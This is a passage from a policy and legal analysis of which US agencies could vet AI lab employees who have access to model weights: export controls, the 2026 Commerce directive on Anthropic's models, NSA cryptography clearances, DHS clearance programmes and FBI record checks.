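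The rule also applies only to controlled technology, and the status of model weights is uncertain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can contain controlled technology even if the model is not controlled. If Wei tested whether an unreleased model could help design a chemical weapon, a successful answer might be an illegal export to him.

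Companies in other industries manage these risks with technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS's guidance lists six elements it looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The company does the personnel screening itself. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades.

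A lab would have to adapt the usual plan, because an ordinary access log records who opened a stored file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Those logs could also help the lab notice if Ruth was misusing a model, even though the deemed-export rule does not cover her.

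### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Commerce tried to use export law much more broadly on June 12, 2026. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

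No employee had prompted the letter. Amazon had told officials that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and the administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger and said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

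Accounts differ on which employees lost access. Mayer Brown says the requirement covered any "foreign person", a term that excludes green-card holders under the export regulations. Anthropic wrote "foreign national", and Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered the company's non-citizen employees. If the letter used the regulations' definition, someone like Tomas could lawfully have kept using the models. But a lab that received such a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, as Anthropic did, might still have excluded him until its lawyers worked out what it meant.

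Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.

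A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS did not already have it. The directive's worldwide scope was also hard to justify, since the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. These objections are stronger for customers than for employees like Wei, because a customer only sends questions to the model. Wei might handle its source code or copy its weights, which looks much more like an ordinary deemed export, though BIS would still have to show that what he received was controlled.

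On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to reverse this decision, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, saying in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that BIS had evaluated the remaining risks. Sexton complains that the administration never explained what had made the models safer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June 12 decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

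Anthropic's foreign employees lost and regained access as a group. The department shut them out in an afternoon and gave them no chance to respond. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that BIS looked at any individual's record before either decision. Just Security, citing a report in The Information, notes that officials had earlier considered going further by barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

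### Screening graded by access

Khawam and Schnabel propose the less drastic approach of vetting employees according to how much harm they could do with their access. They want to keep foreign researchers because American AI depends on them. By one estimate they cite, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. They worry that strict rules would drive these researchers to China, which is already recruiting them.

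Their proposal has three levels:

- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
- Employees who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest examination. The lab could use the government's own criteria for clearances, which cover matters such as foreign influence and money problems, along with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

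The review of contacts comes from the State Department's arms export rules, which look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties. The State Department wrote this test for foreign companies that receive American defense technology, so a US lab could adapt the method but does not already have an exemption under it. The test is still more sensible than a ban based on passports. Such a ban could exclude Wei, who may have left China as a child and have no relatives there, yet miss an American engineer with a business partner in Beijing.

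The proposal would leave some differences in how foreign employees are treated. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens to receive defense technology, and a lab cannot always predict when a model will produce it. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep people like Wei out of certain weapons tests, but they would not exclude him from models in general.

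Khawam and Schnabel see government help as a way around some of California's employment rules. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, state law requires the lab to describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they cannot safely show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules for a small set of AI jobs.

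This solves the lab's problem by making the employee's worse. If an agency recommended keeping Wei away from the weights and neither he nor the lab could see why, he would have little chance of correcting a mistake. The state rules exist partly to prevent that. A programme that kept its evidence secret would need someone independent to see the file and hear the employee's side, and the proposal does not include such a person.

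The proposal is also narrower than the problem it addresses. Khawam and Schnabel wrote it for foreign employees because export law creates the need for it, but their best idea, grading checks by access, doesn't depend on nationality. Ruth can copy the weights as easily as Wei can, so she belongs in the highest level with him. A lab that examined only Wei would miss her. Singling out Tomas would risk breaking the federal law against citizenship discrimination, which protects most green-card holders.

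The plan would not make Commerce the sponsor either. Khawam and Schnabel look to the agencies in NSPM-11, in which Commerce has no role, for help with vetting. BIS could help by publishing the level of screening it expects from labs, so that they would not have to guess it from letters to their competitors.

### The department's earlier security unit

Commerce once had a unit that searched for foreign agents, the Investigations and Threat Management Service. In July 2021 the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Roger Wicker, published a report on problems in the unit, based on more than 100 interviews and accounts from over two dozen whistleblowers. That September, the US Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), written by the department's own lawyers, confirmed many but not all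 of the problems.

The unit grew out of the office that protects the Secretary and the department's buildings. No statute gave it police powers. It relied on a special appointment from the U.S. Marshals Service that let its agents carry guns and make arrests while protecting the Secretary and the department's "critical assets". The unit's leaders stretched "critical assets" to include anything whose compromise would significantly damage "U.S. economic advancement", and used that definition to justify investigating espionage, money laundering and much else.

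George Lee, the unit's director, wrote in 2005 that it might lack legal authority for much of its work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff. In 2017 a department lawyer told him that the appointment covered only the protection of the Secretary and the department. The Marshals Service also interpreted the appointment narrowly, but the unit kept operating until 2021.

Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born hydrologist at the department, was one of the people it investigated. By her account, agents questioned her for seven hours and told her never to discuss it. They then referred her case to the FBI. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 but soon dropped the case. An administrative judge later found that the information she had shared with a Chinese official was public.

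The unit also investigated people who did not work for the department. A whistleblower told Senate Commerce Committee staff that agents ran the names of people connected to foreign visitors through classified databases without evidence against them. In 2020 the unit began logging social media posts that criticised the census and checked most of them against classified databases. Most of the Twitter accounts it monitored had fewer than 100 followers.

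Both reports describe searches of the department's servers for Mandarin phrases, made to find employees with links to Chinese recruitment programmes. The US Department of Commerce review confirmed such searches at four bureaus, including NIST, which now houses CAISI. Some search terms named particular programmes, but others were as general as the word "thousand".

Whistleblowers also alleged that agents searched for ethnic surnames and kept cases open because of employees' ancestry. The department's lawyers found no evidence of the surname searches, and no firsthand or documentary evidence that bias motivated any specific case. They acknowledged that the state of the unit's records and its lack of supervision made it hard to reassure people. Their findings are a weak defence, because disproving the accusation would require good records.

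The unit had about 1,945 open cases when the review began, and agents had not worked on up to 90 percent of them since before January 2020. The lawyers found only two investigations that had led to criminal charges. The department suspended the unit's work in 2021 and then announced that it would disband the unit. It also promised to make clear that it has no authority to conduct counterintelligence, Shepardson reported. In December 2022, Senators Wicker and Grassley were still pressing the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate (*Letter to Michael Horowitz, Inspector General of the United States*, 2022).

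A new Commerce programme would not necessarily repeat this, because the unit was small, its director had unusual control over it, and the department closed it. But the unit's main defect was a vague mission that its own staff interpreted, and a vetting programme for labs would have the same defect if Commerce started it without a statute. The department's lawyers thought routine security investigations of its staff could continue, because Commerce employs them and owns the computers they use. Those reasons don't cover Ruth, since Commerce neither employs her nor owns her computer.

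The disclaimer about counterintelligence creates another difficulty. A Commerce lawyer could argue that vetting is not counterintelligence, because the executive order on intelligence excludes personnel security programmes from its definition. That might let Commerce send questionnaires and check court records, but it would still have to ask the FBI or an intelligence agency whether a foreign service had recruited Wei.

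### Would the labs still trust CAISI?

The best reason to choose Commerce is that the labs already work with it. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact for testing, and five leading developers let it examine their models under voluntary agreements. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Commerce is also a civilian department, so a researcher who refuses to help build weapons might object less to filling in its questionnaire than the Pentagon's. It would also have no military contract with a lab to lose in a dispute over how the armed forces may use a model.

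The labs trust CAISI with their models, but their employees may not trust it with their private lives. CAISI's evaluators rely on lab engineers to explain how a model works and where its safeguards are weak. If the same office decided whether those engineers could keep their access, they might become more careful about what they said. An engineer who had argued with an evaluator over a test result might also wonder whether the argument would affect their next security review.

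CAISI would face pressure in the other direction as well. Sexton points out that a lab can withdraw from testing at any time. If CAISI found a serious problem with a lab's most valued researcher, it would have to weigh that finding against the risk of losing access to the lab's next model. Nobody has tried combining vetting with voluntary testing, so we can't say how often either problem would arise. But CAISI gets a lot from voluntary testing and would be risking it for a job that another agency could do.

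CAISI's recent troubles increase this risk. White House officials objected to Burns because he had worked at Anthropic, and many engineers at other labs have worked there too. If CAISI's officials report informally to the White House, those engineers could reasonably ask who else would see their files. A statute could protect the files and fix the criteria, but CAISI does not yet have one.

Commerce could put the vetting in BIS to separate it from the testers. BIS already handles named applications and has trained investigators. However, its agents also look for export violations, so a lab that candidly reported Wei's foreign contacts might be giving them evidence against itself. Labs would also be reluctant to send the Secretary a list of their foreign staff, because they have known since June 2026 that he can use export law to cut off those employees without warning. The RAND study considers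 a regulator inside Commerce instead, but that would require a new law.

Under existing law, Commerce is better suited to setting vetting standards than to sponsoring lab staff for vetting. CAISI could publish a standard that matches the level of each check to the person's access and applies to citizens and foreigners alike. BIS could then announce that a lab which follows the standard has met the personnel-screening part of a technology control plan. Neither step would require Commerce to open a file on anyone. A lab that had checked Wei under the standard could show BIS a record of that check if another letter arrived.

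## The intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies are an obvious choice of sponsor because they could check job candidates and staff against their own secret reports. Neither a lab nor the Commerce Department can find out on its own whether Wei, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, appears in a secret report on Chinese intelligence.

Three intelligence bodies do some work relevant to vetting AI lab staff. The Director of National Intelligence sets vetting policy for the whole government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, advises companies on AI security. The CIA recruits human sources abroad and knows much about how foreign services recruit theirs. The FBI is also part of the intelligence community, but it is a law enforcement agency as well.

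### The Director's power over clearances

Under section 3162a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence is the Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy across the government. The Director issues common standards for investigations, adjudication and continuous vetting, checks whether agencies follow them, and makes agencies recognise each other's clearances. The Director also chooses which agency investigates people and which decides their cases, unless a law already assigns those roles.

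Khawam and Schnabel want labs to borrow the vetting criteria that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. The 13 guidelines are public, so a lab can apply them to its own staff without asking permission.

The Director cannot assign DCSA to investigate Ruth, because Congress gave the Director this power only over people proposed for access to classified information or for a sensitive position, and Ruth has been proposed for neither. The Director may waive an investigative requirement for people in those groups but may not add a new group. Jay Clayton, the current Director, also heads the president's "Super Intelligence Force", but the announcement of the force did not put lab staff under section 3162a.

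The Director's office is also poorly suited to running thousands of cases, because it coordinates other agencies and has no large corps of investigators. The intelligence act for 2026, as published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), includes a plan for "optimized staffing" of the office, which does not seem intended to prepare it for a large new caseload. If Congress created a vetting programme for labs, the Director would be well placed to write its standards and name its investigators, but another agency would have to run it.

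### The ban on the CIA

Section 3036 of title 50 denies the CIA's director any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and any "internal security functions". Congress first imposed these limits in 1947, when many members feared that a spy agency with powers at home would become a secret police. In 1975 a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller found that the CIA had nonetheless compiled files on about 7,200 Americans while investigating foreign influence on the antiwar movement.

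Congress did not define "internal security functions". The term cannot cover all vetting, because the CIA has to investigate its own applicants and contractors. But it does so to protect its own secrets. Screening a private US company's staff to keep foreign spies out of that company would be much closer to what Congress prohibited.

Ruth's consent would not fix this, because the ban isn't hers to waive.

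### What an agency may collect on someone it does not suspect

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush substantially revised in 2008, governs what all the intelligence agencies may collect. Each agency applies it through guidelines approved by the Attorney General. The CIA's guidelines date from 2017. The NSA follows a 2016 Defense Department manual, with additional rules for intercepted communications.

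The strictest rules protect US persons, a category that includes citizens and known lawful permanent residents. Ruth and Tomas are both US persons. Neither works for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, and nobody suspects them of anything. Without their consent, an agency with a relevant mission could still do a few things:

- It could read what they have made public, such as research papers and professional profiles.
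- It could keep foreign intelligence that mentions them, for example a report that a foreign officer planned to approach Ruth at a conference.
- If it reasonably believed that one of them might be a useful source or contact, it could check whether that person was suitable and credible.

Intelligence agencies other than the FBI face tight limits on investigating US persons. They may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about US persons' domestic activities. With narrow exceptions, they may physically follow a US person in the country only if that person is a current or former employee or contractor of an intelligence agency, or has applied to become one. Under the Defense Department's manual, the NSA can collect counterintelligence information about a US person if it reasonably believes that the person is working for a foreign power, is about to, or is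 in contact with someone who is. Almost no one in a vetting programme would meet that test.

The CIA is therefore allowed to look into Ruth if it hopes she will describe a foreign laboratory she has visited, but not to help her employer decide whether to trust her with the model weights.

Under the order, agencies may collect information about a person with that person's consent. A lab employee could fill in a questionnaire about foreign contacts and allow an agency to search its files for their name. But the NSA may collect this information only if it needs it for an existing mission. An NSA lawyer could argue that the mission is counterintelligence, since the questions would help detect foreign spying on American AI. That argument is reasonable for questions about foreign contacts but weaker for questions about drug use or gambling debts.

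The 1981 version of the order excluded personnel security programmes from its definition of counterintelligence, but the 2008 revision dropped that exclusion. The change helps the NSA's legal case for vetting lab staff and makes it harder for the Commerce Department to argue that it could vet them without doing counterintelligence.

Even after consenting to vetting, a lab employee might find it hard to see what an agency had written about them. The Privacy Act lets the CIA exempt its files from many of the Act's requirements, including the requirement to let people read and correct their records.

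Wei is not a US person, so the agencies have more freedom to collect information about him, though they would still generally need a court order to tap his phone in San Francisco. An intelligence agency could therefore have the most freedom to investigate the employees whom DCSA has the most trouble clearing. That is an advantage, but an agency that focused on the people it could most easily investigate under the law would examine foreigners closely and citizens hardly at all.

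### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and Congress wrote the center into law in the intelligence act for 2025. The center mostly gives advice. In 2024 it published, with the FBI and allied agencies, a guide to deploying AI systems that recommends isolating stored model weights and tightly restricting access to them. In the act for 2026, Congress told the NSA to issue guidance against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*. That guidance could sensibly cover how labs should screen staff.

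A lab with a good relationship with the center might prefer it to a regulator as a sponsor. The NSA understands attacks on computer systems better than almost any other agency, and NSPM-11 names the center as the NSA's channel to the labs. But the center's authority to publish advice on screening does not allow it to vet Ruth, just as NIST's security catalogue does not allow Commerce to vet her.

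The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so a lab that refused to give the Pentagon its list of engineers after Anthropic's dispute with Secretary Hegseth would gain little by giving the list to the NSA.

### The 2027 intelligence bills

Both intelligence committees have approved bills for fiscal year 2027, but neither has become law. The Senate committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, went onto the Senate's calendar on May 20 and was still there on August 5, when the committee published its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026). The House committee approved its bill, H.R. 9624, in a closed session on July 20, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) lists that vote as the bill's last action as of late July. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act as part of the annual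 defense act, so the final text may come out of a larger negotiation.

Under section 308 of the Senate bill, the Director of National Intelligence would have "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", essentially the limits that already apply to the CIA. The Director would remain the Security Executive Agent, because the bill does not repeal section 3162a and setting standards for other agencies is not police work. But personally sponsoring the vetting of private employees is already the weakest of the Director's possible roles, and the bill would weaken it further by inviting the objection that such vetting is an internal security function.

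Section 701 is the most useful provision for labs. It would have the AI Security Center run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies. The definition of "threat information" includes attempts by foreign entities to get into a company's systems secretly or by fraud to acquire its technology. A warning that a foreign intelligence service had placed someone on a lab's staff would probably qualify.

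The pilot might lead to some vetting, although it is not a vetting programme. When choosing participants, the NSA could consider how many cleared employees a company has and whether it is willing to have more. The people reading the intelligence, probably security officers and a few executives, would need access to classified information, whereas most proposals for clearing lab staff involve no such need. Ruth and Tomas would remain uncleared. Section 701 expressly gives the NSA no new authority to collect intelligence on US persons.

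The Senate Intelligence Committee's report describes the pilot as open to frontier AI developers, but the bill limits it to those that provide their AI models or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A participant must also be "a United States citizen", which is a strange requirement for a corporation and one Congress should clarify. The NSA could not exclude a company because of its political views or those of its employees. But a company might no longer qualify if the Defense Department stopped using its models over a policy dispute, which Anthropic's experience this year shows could happen.

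Section 701 also has no procedure for an employee who comes under suspicion. A lab could use a warning to stop theft, presumably including by cutting off the suspect's access. It could not share the intelligence outside the programme without permission, so it might be unable to tell employees what they are accused of. The NSA would have to consult the Director's civil liberties officer about the pilot, but that officer would not hear individual cases.

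The rest of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill contains little on vetting company staff. One section would send up to ten intelligence employees a year to work openly as fellows at technology companies and similar organisations, rather than bring company staff into government. Another would repeal a requirement for a report on protecting the privacy and civil rights of Chinese Americans, as part of a general reduction in paperwork. That repeal would be poorly timed if the government were about to start vetting AI researchers.

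Section 709 would require the Director to give the president and Congress a written assessment at least 90 days before Commerce granted an export licence for American model weights. The bill borrows its definition of "export" from export-control law, so the requirement appears to cover deemed exports too. If Wei ever needed a licence to work with weights, his lab might have to wait for the assessment. The assessment would mostly concern the recipient country's export controls and commercial ties, and would reveal very little about Wei.

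The House Intelligence Committee's summary lists measures to "codify and expand" the AI Security Center's role and to strengthen information sharing on AI threats, but none on vetting AI company employees. The closest provision would deny intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they refused entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. That would keep Wei out of a joint project at Los Alamos without any review of his record. Tomas, a Czech citizen, would not be affected.

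### Clearances for code-breaking research

The boldest proposal for vetting lab staff has come from the NSA itself. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on the use of AI to study cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the report, which relies on two anonymous sources. They described three ideas:

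- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA had reason for concern. In *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. On December 2 the NSA and American technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed.

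The NSA has shared its proposed rules with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the government intends them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It also could not determine how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and one source said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian is probably right that the NSA cannot keep a mathematical discovery secret forever, but a delay of a few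 months could still help a lot if it gave banks and software companies time to replace a broken system.

### What authority could support it

A clearance requirement depends on there being classified information to protect, and a lab's mathematical discovery does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Under Executive Order 13526, the current classification order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Cryptology is one of the permitted subjects, but a result that a lab reaches with its own money and computers does not meet that condition.

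The NSA could meet that test with a contract. If it hired a lab to search for weaknesses, the results could be classified from the start, and everyone working on them would need an ordinary security clearance. The agency might also tell the lab's cryptographers what it already knows about certain attacks, which would give them a real need for access. This route is legally sound, but it covers only the contracted work at labs that agree to it.

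Other laws provide less of a basis for vetting. Commerce already controls some technology for defeating encryption, so it could require a licence before Wei saw unpublished work of that kind, but not before Ruth or Tomas did. Published research is generally exempt from the export regulations. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government has no claim to it. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for a cipher device in 1978, but officials withdrew the order after an outcry. A lab can also avoid the Act by not applying for a patent.

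The NSA's lawyers might also look to section 798 of title 18, which makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes and code-breaking. The section defines "classified" to include information that an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons, and an aggressive lawyer could try to apply that to a lab's discovery. Even if a court accepted the argument, the section would let the government prosecute someone for revealing the discovery but would not let the NSA choose who may work on it.

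Any rule against uncleared people doing or publishing mathematics would also raise First Amendment problems. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The government can sometimes overcome that protection, and a cryptographic attack that exposed the world's bank accounts would be a strong case for trying. It would have a much better chance if a statute authorized the restriction. Congress passed such a statute for nuclear secrets in 1954 but has never passed an equivalent for cryptography.

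For now, the restrictions appear to depend on the labs' cooperation. That may be enough for a pause, but it would be a weak basis for deciding who keeps a job. If the NSA informally insisted that only cleared people do this research, and the lab therefore removed Tomas from a cryptography project, he could make the same argument as William Greene. A court would want to know what the NSA had threatened to do if the lab refused.

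The proposal would also leave most of the weights unprotected. A cryptographer who studies a broken cipher would need a clearance, but a researcher who trains the general-purpose model that broke it would not, as long as she stayed off the cryptography project. If she sold a copy of the weights, the buyer could use the model to break the cipher again.

One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work in a way that barred them from reading it. A cryptographer who discovered an attack could lose access to their own notes within days. The labs would have to seek exemptions for these researchers or give the research to Americans.

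### Lending the files to another sponsor

The best argument for having an intelligence agency sponsor the vetting is that it already has the relevant information. Its analysts know how reliable a source is and how a foreign service usually disguises its recruits. They might notice that the same supposed headhunter had contacted engineers at three labs, a pattern that no single lab could see. If the agency also ran the vetting, it would not have to give sensitive reports to another department and risk a leak.

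An intelligence agency can supply information for vetting and leave the decision to another agency. In ordinary clearance cases, DCSA can ask other agencies to check their files, then weigh the answers with its other findings. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to help civil authorities where no law forbids it. The Senate bill would make such help easier. Section 501 would let the NSA give its intelligence to any executive branch customer the NSA director considered appropriate. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 609 would confirm the Director of National Intelligence's power to share with other federal agencies.

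An intelligence agency may send the sponsor only a short summary, or forbid it to pass anything on to the lab. American agencies also usually remove the names of US persons from the intelligence reports they circulate, so a sponsor might receive a report about an unnamed engineer at an AI company and have to request the name. Section 602 of the Senate bill would write the procedure for such requests into law, including a requirement to explain in writing why each recipient needs to know the identity. That is a sensible protection for Ruth, though it could slow down an urgent case.

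These problems are easier to solve than the legal ones. The same bill would set up a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, with an intelligence officer as its head and a deputy chosen by the Secretary. The office would protect Commerce, not the labs, but a sponsor could copy the arrangement. An officer posted there could read the original report on Tomas and tell the adjudicator whether it came from an intercepted phone call or a rumour spread by a former colleague.

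## Homeland Security and the FBI

The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already check many people who work outside government and have no classified contract, including port workers and scientists who handle anthrax. They mostly search databases for a name or a set of fingerprints, which is much faster and cheaper than a clearance investigation. A lab that wanted pass-fail screening would probably approach these two agencies first.

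### Nevo's proposal for CISA

The most likely sponsor within Homeland Security is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It has run exercises with AI companies on responding to cyberattacks. Mitch and colleagues suggest that CISA or the NSA may be better suited than CAISI to intelligence-driven work with the labs.

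In 2025 Nevo proposed that CISA work with DCSA to develop screening for AI staff who have access to sensitive systems. Nevo wants the screening to address threats such as bribery, extortion and job candidates planted by a foreign service, without slowing hiring too much. The proposal takes up one short paragraph of a much broader security plan. Nevo does not specify what the checks would cover, whether the agencies would run them or only design them, or what would happen to someone who failed.

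How much the law would have to change depends on who runs the screening. Nevo says the screening may need updates to "relevant legal frameworks" and exceptions to employment law, but does not name the laws. If CISA designed a process and the labs ran it, employment law would be the main obstacle, because CISA already advises infrastructure companies on insider threats. If CISA or DCSA ran the checks, the legal updates that Nevo says may be needed would be necessary, because exceptions to employment law would not give either agency a mission to vet lab staff or access to records.

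### Clearances without a classified contract

Homeland Security already clears some people whose companies have no classified contract. The programme dates from 2006, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018). President Obama's Executive Order 13549 set common rules in 2010 for sharing classified information with states, localities, tribes and companies, and Congress later wrote the application process into law.

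Suppose a lab's head of security wanted a clearance through this programme. The process would run as follows:

1. A federal employee nominates her and explains in writing why she needs the clearance. This could be one of the security advisers whom CISA assigns to work with companies. Neither she nor the lab can make the nomination.
2. A senior CISA official approves or rejects the nomination. Only after approval does CISA ask for her Social Security number and her date and place of birth.
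3. She fills in the usual clearance questionnaire and submits fingerprints, and DCSA now handles the investigation.
4. Homeland Security's own security office decides whether to grant the clearance, normally at the Secret level. It emails the decision to her and to the office that handled her application. The DHS description does not include telling her employer.

Homeland Security is the sponsor here in the full sense, and DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) uses that word for its role. The programme is small. CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2023) gives an expected total of about 550 nominations a year, 110 fewer than the previous estimate. One and a half full-time staff handled the paperwork. The number of people who receive a clearance each year should be somewhat lower than 550,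 but the total who hold one will be higher because a clearance lasts for years.

The programme exists to let the government warn companies about threats. In a Federal Register notice, CISA (2023) described the clearances as "needed for sharing classified information". If CISA learned from a secret source that foreign hackers had found a way into the lab's storage system, the head of security would have to read the report to stop them. The clearance would cover her access to that report but not to the weights.

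Executive Order 13691, from 2015, has the same purpose. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide who is eligible for a clearance to further "cybersecurity information sharing among critical infrastructure partners", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*. Homeland Security also does much of the work that would normally fall to a cleared company's own security officer. That would help a lab new to classified work, but only with handling the government's information.

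### Would a frontier lab qualify?

A lab could probably get a few people into the programme. *Title 6, §662* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to offer the application process to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, certain industry groups and anyone else the Secretary selects. The last category is broad enough to include a lab even if nobody has decided whether the lab counts as critical infrastructure.

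If that question did arise, the lab would have a reasonable case. CISA (2026) lists information technology among the critical infrastructure sectors, and federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A lab could argue that it qualifies because hospitals, banks and government offices now depend on its models. But the definition concerns the loss of a service, and copying the weights, the secret the lab most wants to protect, would leave the service running.

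An AI lab might not get priority for clearances from Homeland Security. In Executive Order 13636, from 2013, President Obama told the department to speed up clearances for companies whose failure could be catastrophic, but to leave commercial information technology products and consumer services off its list of such companies. The lab might also have trouble finding out whom to ask. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) give its staff accurate information on who starts clearance applications, which employees are eligible and whether the number of clearances is limited. TSA has since written standard procedures for transport companies.

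Ruth would not get a clearance through CISA's programme. It does not require a contract, but CISA cites the 1995 clearance order among its authorities, and that order requires a need for access to classified information, which she does not have. Tomas has no such need either. He is also not a US citizen, and the nomination form includes a question about citizenship.

### Why a lab cannot simply order an FBI check

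The FBI keeps the national collection of criminal records, which it searches by fingerprint. A fingerprint search is more reliable than a name search because it can distinguish between people with the same name. Under section 534 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General collects these records and exchanges them with authorised officials of federal, state, local and tribal governments, and with penal and other institutions, for their official use. The section does not include ordinary private employers among these recipients. The FBI can stop sharing records with a recipient that discloses them outside its department or related agencies.

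The FBI once shared the records more freely. In 1965 Los Angeles police arrested Dale Menard, held him for two days and released him without charge. The FBI kept the record of his arrest, and he sued. In *Menard v. Mitchell* (1971), a federal judge in Washington ruled that the FBI had no authority to send arrest records outside the federal government for employment or licensing. The judge worried that one employer after another could hold an arrest against someone who was never convicted.

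Congress restored part of the practice in 1972 with Public Law 92-544. The law lets the FBI share records with federally chartered or insured banks to protect their security. It also lets the FBI share them with state and local officials for employment and licensing, if a state statute authorises the check and the Attorney General approves that statute. The Justice Department expects the statute to require fingerprints and to identify a specific category of worker. A government office receives the records and decides whether the person is fit for the job, and the employer usually learns only the decision.

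A private employer therefore normally needs a statute that covers its kind of work. Congress has passed such statutes for several industries, including nuclear power plants and securities firms. A 2004 law gave companies that employ security guards access to the records, so a lab's security guard may have passed a national fingerprint check that the lab cannot order for Ruth. In 2006 the Attorney General recommended that Congress give private employers broader access, with privacy protections, but Congress has not adopted a general rule.

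Public Law 92-544 allows an option missing from the federal proposals for the labs. California could require fingerprint checks for people who can copy the weights of the most capable models and name a state office to receive the results. If the Attorney General approved the statute, the FBI could run the checks without a federal sponsor. The scheme would cover Ruth and Tomas equally. However, California has generally been making it harder for employers to use criminal records.

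Ruth could also request her own FBI record and show it to the lab, but the lab should be careful about asking her to. California makes it a crime for an employer to ask someone to obtain a copy of their own state record, and lawyers should consider whether demanding the federal one is any safer.

A federal sponsor could request police records under section 9101 instead, but only for one of the purposes listed there.

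### A counterintelligence inquiry is not vetting

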